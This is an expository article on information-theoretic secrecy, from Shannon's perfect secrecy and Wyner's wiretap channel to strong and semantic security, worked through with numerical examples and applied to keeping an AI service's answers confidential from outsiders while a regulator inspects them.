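# Wiretap-channel secrecy and whether AI outputs can be confidential yet open to inspection

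## The parties, the question and the measures of information

Information-theoretic secrecy is the study of how to hide a message from someone who can see a signal carrying it. It measures in bits how much the signal reveals, and its guarantees hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The field dates from 1949, when Claude Shannon showed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* what a perfect cipher requires. Aaron Wyner's *The Wire-Tap Channel* (1975) added the case of an eavesdropper who receives a noisier signal than the intended receiver does. The same mathematics bears on the newer problem of keeping an AI system's outputs confidential from some parties while letting others inspect them. Nobody appears to have published that application. It is an inference from the theorems, and it holds only as far as their premises match how AI services work.

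Suppose a person asks a company's AI system whether to accept a settlement offer from a former employer. The user reads the answer on a screen. The operator, the company that runs the system, keeps a copy in its logs. A regulator (a public authority, or an inspector acting for one) may have the right to examine such answers, and might get the full log, a log without names, or one conversation in a thousand. Someone on the same wireless network intercepts the encrypted packets and sees their sizes and timing. All four parties see something that depends on the answer, but each may see something different.

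The word "monitor" covers anyone other than the operator and the user who observes the outputs, whether a regulator, an auditor or an outsider. With that settled, "confidential but inspectable" can mean three quite different arrangements:

1. The operator reads the outputs and a third-party monitor does not.
2. The operator and the regulator both read the outputs and outsiders do not.
3. The regulator reads the outputs and the operator does not.

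The user reads the answer in every case. Arrangement 1 is ordinary business confidentiality, in which the operator is its own inspector. Arrangement 2 resembles bank supervision, where examiners see books that the public never sees. Arrangement 3 is unusual because the party to be shut out owns the computers that generate the answer. A user who accepts public oversight but does not trust the company, for example, might still want it. The usual engineering approach is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to hide its contents even from the machine's owner.

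An authorised reader is a party the sender wants to reach, and an excluded reader is one who should learn nothing. A regulator can be either, depending on the arrangement. M is the message, X is the signal the sender transmits, Y is what the authorised reader receives and Z is what the excluded reader receives. Secrecy depends on how much Y and Z each reveal about M, and measuring that requires a unit of information.

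### Entropy, equivocation and mutual information

Entropy is the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone looks at it. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)) bits.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely answers has 3 bits. For a yes-or-no quantity with probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula gives the binary entropy function, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If an AI system answers yes to nine in ten questions of some kind, an outsider who knows this rate has only h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about each answer. Entropy also has a practical interpretation, which Grünwald and Vitányi, in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prefer to the abstract one. The best binary code for X uses, on average, at least H(X) digits and at most H(X) + 1.

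Entropy does not measure a message's meaning. The answer to "is this test positive?" carries at most one bit but may be far more sensitive than a long recipe that carries thousands. Entropy also depends on the probabilities that the observer starts with. Shannon granted that an eavesdropper's starting probabilities are often vague, but argued that in practice only extreme errors in them change the results much.

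Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains once someone has seen Y. Shannon's earlier *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) subtracts it from the source's rate to find how much information gets through a noisy line. In one example, a source sends 1,000 random binary digits a second, and the line flips one in a hundred. The receiver's remaining uncertainty is h(0.01) = 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second, so 919 bits a second get through. Subtracting only the wrong digits would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. The same method would give 500 bits a second for a line of pure noise, since half the digits come out right by chance.

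Shannon called this remaining uncertainty the equivocation. Here it is 81 bits a second, which is the rate at which a helper who could see both ends of the line would have to send corrections for the receiver to repair the message. Secrecy requires low equivocation for the authorised reader and high equivocation for the excluded one.

Mutual information is what the observation removed from the uncertainty:

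I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

For the line described above, the mutual information is 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits per digit. Mutual information is symmetric, so Y gives as much information about X as X gives about Y, and it is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. The leakage is I(M;Z), the mutual information between the message M and what the excluded reader sees, Z.

### Noisy channels and their capacity

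The garbling line is a binary symmetric channel, which flips each binary digit with probability p, independently of the others. The capacity C of a channel is the largest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution can produce. For the binary symmetric channel, an even mix of 0s and 1s achieves this maximum, and C = 1 − h(p).

| Flip probability p | Equivocation h(p), bits per digit | Capacity 1 − h(p), bits per digit |
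|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.25 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Flipping one digit in ten reduces a channel's capacity by nearly half. Flipping nine in ten reduces it by the same amount, because a reader who knows the error rate can invert every digit and be left with one error in ten. The information lost depends on how hard the errors are to predict, not just on how frequent they are.

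Capacity matters because it limits how fast information can be sent over a noisy channel with almost no errors. Repeating every digit many times suppresses errors, but it drives the rate of transmission towards zero. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* proves that this loss of rate is avoidable, because at any rate below C there are codes that make the probability of error as small as one likes. No such codes exist at rates above C, where the receiver is left with an equivocation at least as large as the excess of the rate over C.

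In one small artificial case, a code reaches the limit. Noise acts on blocks of seven digits and either leaves a block alone or flips exactly one digit, with all eight outcomes equally likely. Identifying the outcome takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which leaves at most four bits per block for the message, so the capacity is 4/7 of a bit per digit. A code built by Richard Hamming's method achieves exactly this rate. Four digits carry the message and three are parity checks, and the pattern of failed checks gives the position of any error.

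### Processing cannot add information

Often one party sees only what another has already handled. A regulator may receive a log after the operator's software has summarised it or blacked out parts of it. The data-processing inequality governs such cases. If Z depends on the message M only through Y, so that someone or something produced Z from Y alone, then

I(M;Z) ≤ I(M;Y).

Further processing of a signal, whether by a fixed rule or with some randomness, cannot add information about the message. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (2016) puts the inequality in terms of communication, stating that no local decoding by a receiver can increase the information the received signal contains about the message.

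The exercise solutions in Boulder Theoretical Biophysics' *Neuroscience Mini-course* (2019) give a short proof. Z is a processed version of Y, so it adds no information about M once Y is known, and H(M|Y,Z) = H(M|Y). Removing Y cannot reduce the uncertainty, so H(M|Z) ≥ H(M|Y). Subtracting both sides from H(M) gives the inequality. For example, if random digits pass through two binary symmetric channels in a row, each with p = 0.1, a digit ends up wrong when exactly one channel flips it, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The mutual information falls from 0.531 bits per digit after the first channel to 0.320 after the second.

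The inequality limits what a reader can learn, but a reader may learn much less than the limit allows. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) lists benefits that processing still has, such as making a computation tractable or reducing the effect of noise. A regulator with good software may well learn more from a redacted log than an operator who has the full log but never opens it. The limit also applies only to a reader with no other source. If the regulator has both the redacted log and the user's own screenshot, the screenshot can restore what the redaction removed.

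In arrangement 3, the regulator reads the answers and the operator does not. If every answer reaches the regulator through the operator, the regulator's copy is a processed version of the operator's, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than the operator's copy does. The regulator would therefore need something the operator lacks, and the classical candidate is a key.

### Perfect secrecy and the one-time pad

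Shannon made assumptions that favour the eavesdropper. He assumed that the enemy intercepts the whole enciphered text, has unlimited time and labour, and knows everything about the cipher system, including how the parties choose their keys, except the particular key in use. He acknowledged that real enemies often know less about the system, but thought it safe to assume they know it, and realistic in the long run, because users must expect others to discover their system eventually.

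Perfect secrecy means that, for every enciphered text the enemy might intercept, each possible message is as probable after the interception as before. In the notation above, with X as the enciphered text, H(M|X) = H(M), or equivalently I(M;X) = 0.

The one-time pad, which Shannon knew as the Vernam system, meets this standard. Sender and receiver share a key, which is a string of random binary digits. The sender combines it with the message digit by digit, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ, and the receiver repeats the operation to recover the message. In an example from Bloch and Barros's *Physical-Layer Security*, the message 01010001101 and the key 10011000101 produce 11001001000. Someone who sees this result without the key learns nothing about the message, because for every eleven-digit message there is exactly one key that would have produced it, and all the keys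 were equally likely.

Every cipher with perfect secrecy needs a long key. Any one key must turn different messages into different enciphered texts, or the receiver could not decipher them, so there are at least as many enciphered texts as messages. Under perfect secrecy, each message must be able to produce every one of these texts, since otherwise seeing a text would rule some message out. A given message needs a different key to produce each text, so there are at least as many keys as texts, and therefore at least as many keys as messages. In terms of entropy, H(K) ≥ H(M), where K is the key, which means the key needs at least one secret bit for every bit of information in the message. Compressing the message first shortens the key a little, because it removes predictable material that needs no hiding, and the key then has to match only the compressed length.

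With a shorter key, secrecy runs out as the enemy intercepts more text, sometimes within a few letters. Shannon took a random passage from a book ("creases to ...", starting inside the word "increases") and enciphered it by shifting every letter the same distance along the alphabet. There are 26 possible shifts, so the key holds 4.7 bits. Converted from his decimal units to bits, the enemy's equivocation was 4.1 after one intercepted letter, 3.2 after two, 2.0 after three and 0.9 after four. After four letters, two readings were still possible, and the wrong one was more likely (0.63 against 0.37) until the fifth letter ruled it out.

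Encrypting an AI service's answers with a one-time pad would be awkward but possible. Suppose the service produces a hundred million answers a day, each a kilobyte after compression, and its operator wants to send them all to a regulator this way. The two would use up 100 gigabytes of fresh random key every day. A courier could carry that on a single disk, but both sides would have to generate it, guard it and never reuse any of it.

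Practical encryption therefore offers a weaker guarantee. It uses a short key for a long message and relies on the computation needed to break it. The enciphered text then contains information about the message, and according to Bloch and Barros, only computational complexity keeps the eavesdropper from extracting it. They add that the hardness assumptions behind public-key systems remain unproven. Still, ordinary encryption can already serve arrangement 2, with the key held by the operator and the regulator but not by outsiders. Noise might offer secrecy without a key to distribute or any assumption about the eavesdropper's computing power.

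### When everyone receives the same signal

In Shannon's model, secrecy depends entirely on the key because the eavesdropper receives exactly what the receiver does. If both hold the same X and know the code, then without a secret key the eavesdropper can work out anything from X that the receiver can. The key is the only difference between the two that the model allows.

Bloch and Barros describe this assumption as a worst case, corresponding to error correction that removes whatever noise the line adds. Maurer and Wolf (1997), in *Unconditionally Secure Secret-Key Agreement and the Intrinsic Conditional Mutual Information*, call it apparently innocent but very restrictive, since every transmission travels as an analog signal subject to noise, and an enemy will often be at least slightly unsure of what the legitimate receiver got. Their point is about physical signals and may not apply to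 text, which computers copy without error.

Shannon observed that, to a codebreaker, a cipher is almost identical to a noisy channel, with the randomly chosen key acting as the noise. He therefore adopted equivocation, already used for noisy channels, as his measure of secrecy. He came close to the next step, which is to use real noise on the eavesdropper's line in place of the key.

An eavesdropper who receives every digit of an answer through a binary symmetric channel with p = 0.1 still gets 0.531 bits per digit, and nine digits in ten are correct, so noise alone does not keep the answer secret. Spreading a single secret digit over a very long random block hides it, but the transmission rate then falls towards zero. Wyner asked whether a sender could have both near-perfect secrecy and a rate that stays above zero, and proved that this is possible whenever the eavesdropper's channel is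 the noisier one.

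## Secrecy capacity: how noise can hide a message without a key

Wyner's model has one sender and two listeners. An encoder turns K message bits into a string of N digits and sends it over the main channel to the authorised reader. The eavesdropper taps the line at the reader's end and receives the reader's signal through a second noisy channel, which adds new errors to those from the main channel. Information theorists therefore call the eavesdropper's channel degraded.

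The sender and the authorised reader share no key. Wyner allowed the encoder to be stochastic, meaning that it picks at random among several strings for the same message. The eavesdropper knows the whole code, including which strings can stand for which message, but not which string the encoder will pick. The authorised reader doesn't know this in advance either, so the random choice does not serve as a shared key.

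Wyner scored a code by two numbers. The rate R is K/N, the number of message bits per transmitted digit, if the message bits behave like fair coin tosses. The equivocation d is the eavesdropper's remaining uncertainty per message bit, H(M|Z)/K, which is 1 if the tap reveals nothing and 0 if it reveals everything. A pair (R, d) is achievable if some code comes as close to both numbers as one likes while the reader's error rate stays as small as one likes. The secrecy capacity, C_s, is the largest rate achievable with d = 1. (Later authors tightened this definition of secrecy, without changing the capacity.)

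### Hiding one bit in a parity

Wyner began with an error-free main channel and a tap that flips each digit with probability p. If p = 0.1, a sender who transmits the message uncoded gets R = 1 and d = h(0.1) = 0.469, so the eavesdropper learns more than half of it.

The sender can do better on secrecy by spreading one message bit over N digits. To send a 0, the encoder picks at random among all N-digit strings with an even number of 1s, and to send a 1 it picks among those with an odd number. With N = 3, a 0 becomes 000, 011, 101 or 110. The reader counts the 1s and recovers the bit without error. The eavesdropper can count them too, but the count comes out wrong whenever the tap has flipped an odd number of digits. The chance that it has flipped an even number is

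½ + ½(1 − 2p)^N.

For one digit, the eavesdropper is right with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1, an edge of 0.8. Each further digit multiplies the edge by 0.8. At N = 10 the edge is 0.107, so the eavesdropper's best guess is right 55.4% of the time and the equivocation is h(0.554), or about 0.992 bits.

| Digits per message bit, N | Rate | Chance that the eavesdropper's parity is right | Equivocation, bits |
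|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.820 | 0.680 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.664 | 0.921 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.554 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.506 | 0.9999 |

Secrecy improves very quickly with N, but the rate is only 1/N.

### Coset coding

The parity scheme divides all N-digit strings into two groups, and the message determines the group. Coset coding, which Wyner based on an idea of his colleague C. Mallows, uses many more groups, so each choice of group conveys many message bits.

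Hamming's seven-digit code, for example, contains 16 of the 128 possible strings. Flipping the same digit in all 16 gives a second group of 16, called a coset, which shares no string with the first. Each of the seven digits gives a different coset, so the code and its cosets divide the 128 strings into eight groups. The sender uses three message bits to choose a group and four coin tosses to choose a string within it. The reader computes the three parity checks and identifies the group by which ones fail.

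Now suppose that the tap has the artificial noise for which Hamming's code is ideal, with at most one flip per block and eight equally likely outcomes. For any string the eavesdropper might receive, each of the eight groups could have produced it through exactly one of the eight noise outcomes. Because these outcomes are equally likely, the eight messages are too, and the eavesdropper has learned nothing. This is perfect secrecy at a rate of 3/7, with noise in place of a one-time pad's key. The tap still delivers exactly four bits of information per block, but the sender's random choice also takes four bits, which leaves none to reveal the message.

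Ordinary noise hides the message less well. If the tap flips each of the seven digits independently with probability 0.1, it leaves nearly half of all blocks untouched and sometimes flips several digits at once. The same code then leaves the eavesdropper with 2.45 bits of uncertainty about a three-bit message, so about half a bit leaks from every block. Longer blocks fix this. In a block of 10,000 digits, the tap will almost always flip close to 1,000, and all the ways of flipping that many are about equally likely, so the noise closely resembles the artificial kind.

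Wyner's proof for this case needs a large parity-check code that corrects the tap's errors. Peter Elias had already shown that such codes exist at any rate below the tap's capacity, here 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531. In blocks of 1,000 digits, then, the sender can use about 531 coin tosses to choose a string within a group, which leaves about 469 message bits to choose the group. An identity shows why the message stays hidden:

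I(M;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|M).

The first term on the right is everything the tap reveals about the transmitted string, at most 531 bits. The second is what the tap would reveal about the string to someone who already knew the message. That person would only have to find the right string within one group, and they would succeed because each group is a good code for the tap, gaining about 531 bits. The difference is close to zero. Merhav (2006), in *Shannon's Secrecy System With Informed Receivers and its Application to Systematic Coding*, summarises this by saying that the wiretapper can decode only the randomisation bits, which have nothing to do with the source. This picture is useful, but the eavesdropper could decode those bits only after learning the message some other way.

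The rate is therefore h(0.1) = 0.469 with near-perfect secrecy, nearly five times the rate of the ten-digit parity scheme. This is the highest possible rate at that level of secrecy, because Wyner proved that R × d can never exceed h(p) when the main channel is error-free. A sender who uses only 400 coin tosses and sends 600 message bits leaks the 131 bits that the tap can carry beyond those 400. The equivocation falls to 0.78, and R × d is 0.6 × 0.78, which is again 0.469.

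### The formula for a degraded channel

When the main channel is noisy too, the secrecy capacity of a degraded wiretap channel is

C_s = max [I(X;Y) − I(X;Z)],

where the maximum is over all probability distributions for the input X. The sender looks for the input that gives the reader the largest lead over the eavesdropper, which need not be the input that gives the reader the most information. Wyner also showed that C_s is at least the difference between the two channels' ordinary capacities. Any gap in capacity, however small, thus allows some secrecy.

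For two binary symmetric channels the best input is an even mix of 0s and 1s. El Gamal and Kim (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory*, give the result as h(p₂) − h(p₁), where p₁ is the reader's error rate and p₂ the eavesdropper's, or zero if the eavesdropper has the lower error rate. (Both rates are at most one half.) If the reader gets 5% of the digits wrong and the eavesdropper 20%, then

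C_s = h(0.20) − h(0.05) = 0.722 − 0.286 = 0.436 bits per digit.

The main channel's full capacity is 0.714 bits per digit, so a block of 1,000 digits can carry about 714 bits to the reader. About 278 of those bits have to be random, which leaves about 436 for the message.

The proof that this rate is achievable replaces Wyner's neat groups with random ones. In El Gamal and Kim's version, applied to the same example, the sender publishes a list of about 2^714 random strings, the most that the reader can tell apart. The sender then divides the strings into 2^436 bins, one for each message, with about 2^278 strings in each. To send a message, the encoder picks a string at random from its bin. The reader finds the one string on the list that fits the received signal and looks up its bin. The eavesdropper's noisier signal fits about 2^436 strings scattered across the bins, so no message stands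 out. To ensure this, the sender makes the bins slightly larger than the tap's capacity requires, so that every bin contains many strings that fit the eavesdropper's signal.

This argument shows that a randomly chosen list works on average, so a good list exists, but nobody could store or search 2^714 strings. *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel* (2012) stresses that the early results on secrecy capacity all prove existence in this way, without an explicit construction. Constructions came later, including one in Gulcu and Barg's *Achieving Secrecy Capacity of the Wiretap Channel and Broadcast Channel* (2014), which reached the capacity of the general wiretap channel with polar codes, a family of structured error-correcting codes.

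The other half of the proof shows that no code can do better. Write Xᴺ, Yᴺ and Zᴺ for whole blocks of N digits. If the reader decodes reliably, Yᴺ must contain nearly all of the message, so NR is at most I(M;Yᴺ) plus a small error. If the message is secret, I(M;Zᴺ) is also small, and subtracting it changes little. Up to these small terms,

NR ≤ I(M;Yᴺ) − I(M;Zᴺ) = I(M;Yᴺ|Zᴺ) ≤ I(Xᴺ;Yᴺ|Zᴺ) ≤ N·C_s.

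The equality holds because the eavesdropper's signal is a noisier version of the reader's. The next step follows from the data-processing inequality because the message affects the two signals only through the transmitted string. The last step splits the block into single digits, which is valid because the noise acts on each digit separately, and each digit contributes at most C_s. The argument holds for any code, so a higher rate requires different channels or a key.

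### When neither channel is a worse copy of the other

Wyner's model assumes that the eavesdropper receives the reader's own signal with noise added, which is seldom true in practice. Two radio receivers in different rooms, for example, each pick up their own noise. *Secure Communication over Fading Channels* (Liang, Poor and Shamai, 2007) shows that the secrecy capacity depends only on how each channel behaves by itself, whether or not the two listeners' errors coincide. In the example with error rates of 5% and 20%, flipping one in six of the reader's digits at random would produce the eavesdropper's rate of 20%, so the formula for degraded channels applies even if the eavesdropper's errors don't arise that way.

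Some pairs of channels can't be ranked in this way. Suppose that the main channel still flips one digit in ten, but the tap erases digits, so that the eavesdropper receives some of them perfectly and knows which ones are missing. Adding noise to the reader's signal can't reproduce the eavesdropper's certainty. In 1978, Imre Csiszár and János Körner found the secrecy capacity for every pair of channels of the discrete, memoryless type, in which the symbols come from a finite set and the noise acts on each one separately. Ozel and Ulukus (2011), in *Wiretap Channels*, restate it as

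C_s = max [I(V;Y) − I(V;Z)].

The new variable V stands one step before the transmitted signal. The sender encodes the message in V and then passes V through a noisy process of their own choosing to get X. Deliberate noise lowers the information that reaches both listeners, so it seems perverse to add any. It helps when it hurts the eavesdropper more:

lead on V = lead on X − lead on the added noise.

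Each lead is the reader's information minus the eavesdropper's. The last lead, I(X;Y|V) − I(X;Z|V), is negative if the eavesdropper learns more about the added noise than the reader does, and subtracting it then raises the total.

A sender can sometimes hide a message even from an eavesdropper whose channel has a higher capacity than the reader's. Suppose the tap erases 40% of the digits, which gives it a capacity of 0.6 bits per digit, against 0.531 for the reader. If the sender flips 19% of the digits at random before transmitting them, the reader gets 0.186 bits of information about V per digit and the eavesdropper gets 0.179. Ozel and Ulukus's formula confirms that the maximum secrecy rate for this pair of channels is about 0.006 bits per digit. The sender can therefore hide about six bits in a block of 1,000 digits, which shows that secrecy is possible here but is too little to be of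 much practical use.

Csiszár and Körner also showed that secrecy is impossible exactly when the tap is "less noisy" than the main channel, meaning that it gives at least as much information about V for every V the sender could construct. The difference in the formula is then never positive, so C_s is zero. Otherwise, some V gives the reader more information than the tap gets, and C_s is positive. If the reader's error rate is 10%, this happens exactly when the tap's erasure rate exceeds 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The threshold comes from very faint signals, where the sender's own noise has almost completely obscured V. A 10% flip rate then preserves a fraction 0.8² = 0.64 of the remaining information, while an erasing tap preserves the fraction it doesn't erase, so the two are equal at an erasure rate of 0.36.

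If the main channel is less noisy than the eavesdropper's, V is unnecessary and Wyner's simpler formula applies; *The Secrecy Capacity of Cost-Constrained Wiretap Channels* (2020) gives a short derivation. El Gamal and Kim show that the same simplification holds under a weaker condition, that the main channel is "more capable", meaning I(X;Y) is at least I(X;Z) for every input distribution. According to *On a special class of broadcast channels with confidential messages* (1997), if both channels are symmetric and the main one is less noisy, C_s is the difference between their capacities.

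The results above assume an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. In *Beyond the Csiszár-Korner Bound*, Ishai, Korb and colleagues (2022) studied an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer. In their scheme, the sender transmits a random string and publishes a scrambled program that releases the message only to someone who supplies a copy of the string with about 10% of its digits flipped. The reader receives such a copy. An eavesdropper who has lost 30% of the digits and guesses them gets about 15% wrong, so the program doesn't release the message. The scheme works whenever the eavesdropper can't imitate the reader's channel, provided that such programs can be scrambled securely, which is unproven.

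| Digits erased at the tap (reader's error rate 10%) | Position of the eavesdropper | Secrecy without a key |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | Can imitate the reader's channel by guessing | Impossible |
| 20% to 36% | Less noisy channel, but cannot imitate the reader's | Only against limited computing power |
| 36% to 46.9% | Higher capacity, but not less noisy | Possible with deliberate noise |
| Above 46.9% | Lower capacity | Possible |

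The first row matters most for anything that computers copy exactly. An eavesdropper who receives every digit correctly can add errors to imitate a noisier reader, and so decode whatever that reader can. This is true even if the eavesdropper's computing power is assumed to be limited.

### Signals with Gaussian noise

Radio receivers and analog lines add noise to a continuously varying signal instead of flipping digits. The standard model adds a random amount from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to every transmitted value. Its capacity is ½ log₂(1 + S) bits per use, where S is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman (1978), in *The Gaussian Wire-Tap Channel*, proved that the secrecy capacity is again the difference between the two capacities:

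C_s = ½ log₂(1 + S_reader) − ½ log₂(1 + S_eavesdropper).

If the reader's signal-to-noise ratio is 15 and the eavesdropper's is 3, their channel capacities are ½ log₂ 16 = 2 and ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bits per use, respectively. The secrecy capacity C_s is the difference, 1 bit per use.

Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman give a short argument for why the code works. Suppose the eavesdropper could work out the secret message, which is sent at one bit per channel use. The code would then let the eavesdropper read the random material as well, because it is also sent at one bit per use, which is within the capacity of the eavesdropper's channel. The eavesdropper would be receiving two bits per use through a channel that can carry only one, which is impossible. They call this a partial interpretation. It rules out learning the whole message, but the full proof is needed to show that the eavesdropper learns almost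 none of it.

In this example, the sender could replace the random material with a second message, also at one bit per use, and each message would be secret when taken by itself. But because each message hides the other, an eavesdropper who obtains one from some other source may be able to work out the second.

Raising the transmitting power increases C_s only up to a limit, because it also strengthens the eavesdropper's signal. If the power rises tenfold, the ratios become 150 and 30, and C_s rises only from 1 to 1.14. It can't exceed ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16, since the eavesdropper's noise is five times the reader's. The most promising case Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman suggested was an eavesdropper picking up stray electromagnetic radiation from a computer terminal. That signal may be thousands of times weaker than the one on the cable, in which case the sender could hide a message at almost the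 full rate of the line.

### What the theorem assumes

The TU Berlin textbook chapter *The Wiretap Channel* describes how Wyner's result at first looked like a theoretical curiosity, because on a wire nobody can realistically ensure that the eavesdropper gets the worse signal. Interest grew after 2005 with wireless networks, where distance and obstacles make signals differ from place to place. Even so, the 5G standard relies on ordinary encryption for confidentiality. Whether the theorem applies elsewhere depends on five premises.

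1. **The sender knows the quality of both channels.** The code has to contain enough randomness to fill the tap, so the sender needs at least an upper limit on what the tap can carry. Take the Gaussian code designed for ratios of 15 and 3. If the eavesdropper has a better antenna and the true ratio is 7, the tap carries 1.5 bits per use, the random material fills only 1, and about half a bit per use of the message leaks. Neither the sender nor the reader would notice. Accurate knowledge, on the other hand, is valuable. Liang and colleagues consider a sender who knows the state of both channels at every moment. That sender can save the confidential message for the moments when the reader has the better signal, and so keep a secret even from an eavesdropper whose signal is just as good on average.

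2. **The eavesdropper only listens.** In Wyner's model the tap has no effect on what the reader receives. Someone who can also interfere with the line might make the reader's signal the worse of the two. *Cryptographic and Information-theoretic Security Capacities for General Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels* (2026) studies a wiretapper and a jammer together, and assumes that each knows the other's best strategy. Calculations for a passive tap do not cover that case.

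3. **The noise is independent.** It must not depend on the message, and it must strike each digit afresh. The reader's errors and the eavesdropper's may be correlated with each other, as Liang and colleagues showed. But the eavesdropper must have no second source with different errors. Someone with seven separate taps, each wrong 20% of the time, could take a majority vote on every digit and be wrong only 3.3% of the time, which beats the reader's 5%.

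4. **The blocks are long.** Capacity is a limit that codes approach as N grows, and the seven-digit code above leaked half a bit out of three. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (2026) objects that real packets have bounded lengths and can be quite short. It covers channels whose state is uncertain, a problem that earlier work had analysed only for infinitely long blocks, and derives rates that hold without that assumption.

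5. **The sender can choose any encoder.** The sender may transmit whatever strings the code calls for, however meaningless they look, and has an unlimited supply of random digits that the eavesdropper can't predict. Randomness is a real expense. The code for error rates of 5% and 20% consumes 278 random bits in every 1,000 digits. *Broadcast Channels with Confidential Messages by Randomness Constrained Stochastic Encoder* (2012) works out what remains possible when the supply is limited, and counts the cost of deliberate noise as well. In the example with the erasing tap, flipping 19% of the digits takes about 0.7 random bits per digit, more than a hundred times the 0.006 bits of message that it hides.

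## What counts as secret: average leakage, semantic security and harm

Wyner's definition of secrecy, on which the capacity formulas rest, limits only an average. If Z stands for everything the excluded reader receives over a block of N digits, the leakage per digit must tend to zero as the block grows:

I(M;Z)/N → 0.

Information theorists now call this definition weak secrecy. The message M is uniformly random, so every string of message bits is equally likely. In an example from *Hiding Symbols and Functions* (2015), a system that always sends one bit of the message in the clear and hides the rest still meets the definition.

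A whole sentence can leak in the same way. Suppose an operator sends a regulator each day's answers as one long message, using a code that hides everything except the first 800 bits. Those bits can hold 100 characters, enough for "Ms Ortiz should reject the offer, because the tribunal will probably award her more."

| Length of the message | Bits exposed | Leakage per message bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | 800 | 0.01 |
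| 1 megabyte | 800 | 0.0001 |
| 1 gigabyte | 800 | 0.0000001 |

The leakage per bit tends to zero even though outsiders read the sentence every day. The total leakage can even grow without limit, as *The MAC Resolvability Region, Semantic Security and Its Operational Implications* (2017) points out. A code that exposes √n of every n message bits satisfies weak secrecy, yet exposes about 11 kilobytes of a one-gigabyte message. For the service imagined earlier, which sends a hundred million one-kilobyte answers a day, a leakage of one millionth of a bit per bit comes to 800,000 bits a day, enough to reveal a yes or no from 800,000 answers.

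In *Information-Theoretic Key Agreement*, Maurer and Wolf (2000) trace the problem to the order of the limits. For any leakage rate ε, the definition requires a scheme to work only on blocks above some minimum length, and that length may grow faster than ε shrinks. They therefore require strong secrecy, in which the total leakage I(M;Z) tends to zero.

The stronger standard does not reduce the achievable rate. Maurer and Wolf proved this with privacy amplification, which turns a long, partly secret string into a shorter one that is almost completely secret. Suppose the sender and the authorised reader share 1,000 random bits and know that an eavesdropper has 500 of them, but not which 500. They publicly choose a random hash function, which scrambles the 1,000 bits into 470. The eavesdropper lacked 500 bits, 30 more than the length of the result. By a theorem of Bennett and colleagues, the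 eavesdropper's total information about the result is then at most 2⁻³⁰/ln 2, or about a billionth of a bit. Giving up 30 bits provides the same protection for a string of any length, so the effect on the rate approaches zero as the string gets longer. Announcing the hash function also requires some transmission, but Maurer and Wolf keep that small by using extractors, which need only a short random seed.

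### Votes, files and yes-or-no answers

Strong secrecy still assumes a uniformly random message. In *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel*, Mihir Bellare, Stefano Tessaro and Alexander Vardy criticized that assumption because real messages are things like votes, files or exam scores, and an eavesdropper usually has a fair idea of what to expect. Shannon's perfect secrecy holds for any distribution of messages, and they found it curious that wiretap research had dropped this feature, whose importance Shannon understood.

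An AI system's answers are in ordinary language, many follow a template, and for someone who already knows the question the sensitive part is often a yes or a no. The answers are therefore far from random strings. Compression is a reversible relabelling that leaves entropy unchanged, so a yes-or-no answer that outsiders can usually predict is just as predictable after compression. This contradicts the argument, made by some wiretap researchers, that compression makes messages random enough.

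To prove that the assumption matters, Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy turned a good code into a bad one. In a version with small numbers, the original code hides random 100-bit messages from a tap that flips one digit in ten. The altered code begins every transmission with a single digit repeated five times. That digit is 0 if the message is all zeros, 1 if it is all ones, and chosen by a coin toss otherwise.

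A random message is one of those two strings with probability 2⁻⁹⁹, so the alteration adds at most 2⁻⁹⁹ bits to the leakage, which makes no difference by the standard of strong secrecy. Suppose an AI service encodes "no" as 100 zeros and "yes" as 100 ones. The eavesdropper can then take a majority vote over the first five digits and get the answer right 99.1% of the time. *A Stronger Soft-Covering Lemma and Applications* (2015) gives the general reason, which is that mutual information is an average. An average over 2¹⁰⁰ messages can be small even when two of them are badly exposed.

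### Semantic security

One repair is to require a small leakage for every distribution of messages:

max I(M;Z) → 0,

where the maximum is over all probability distributions for M. Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy call this mutual-information security. Since capacity is also a maximum of mutual information, the condition treats everything between the message and the excluded reader as one channel and requires that channel to have almost no capacity.

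Cryptographers prefer a definition based on guessing. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had devised semantic security for ordinary encryption, where the eavesdropper has limited computing power, and Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy adapted it to the wiretap channel, where the power is unlimited. Let f be any function of the message, such as whether an answer advises rejecting an offer. The eavesdropper's advantage is

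Pr[correct guess of f(M) after seeing Z] − Pr[correct guess of f(M) from the message's length alone],

with the best possible strategy in both cases. Semantic security requires this advantage to tend to zero for every function and every distribution of messages. If nine answers in ten are "yes", an outsider who sees nothing can be right 90% of the time by always guessing "yes". Under a scheme with an advantage of 0.001, seeing the signal can raise that to 90.1% at most.

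Protecting every function of the message is a stronger requirement than protecting each bit. An eavesdropper who learns only whether a random message contains an odd or even number of 1s learns nothing about any single bit. But if the message consists of two yes-or-no test results, the eavesdropper knows whether they agree.

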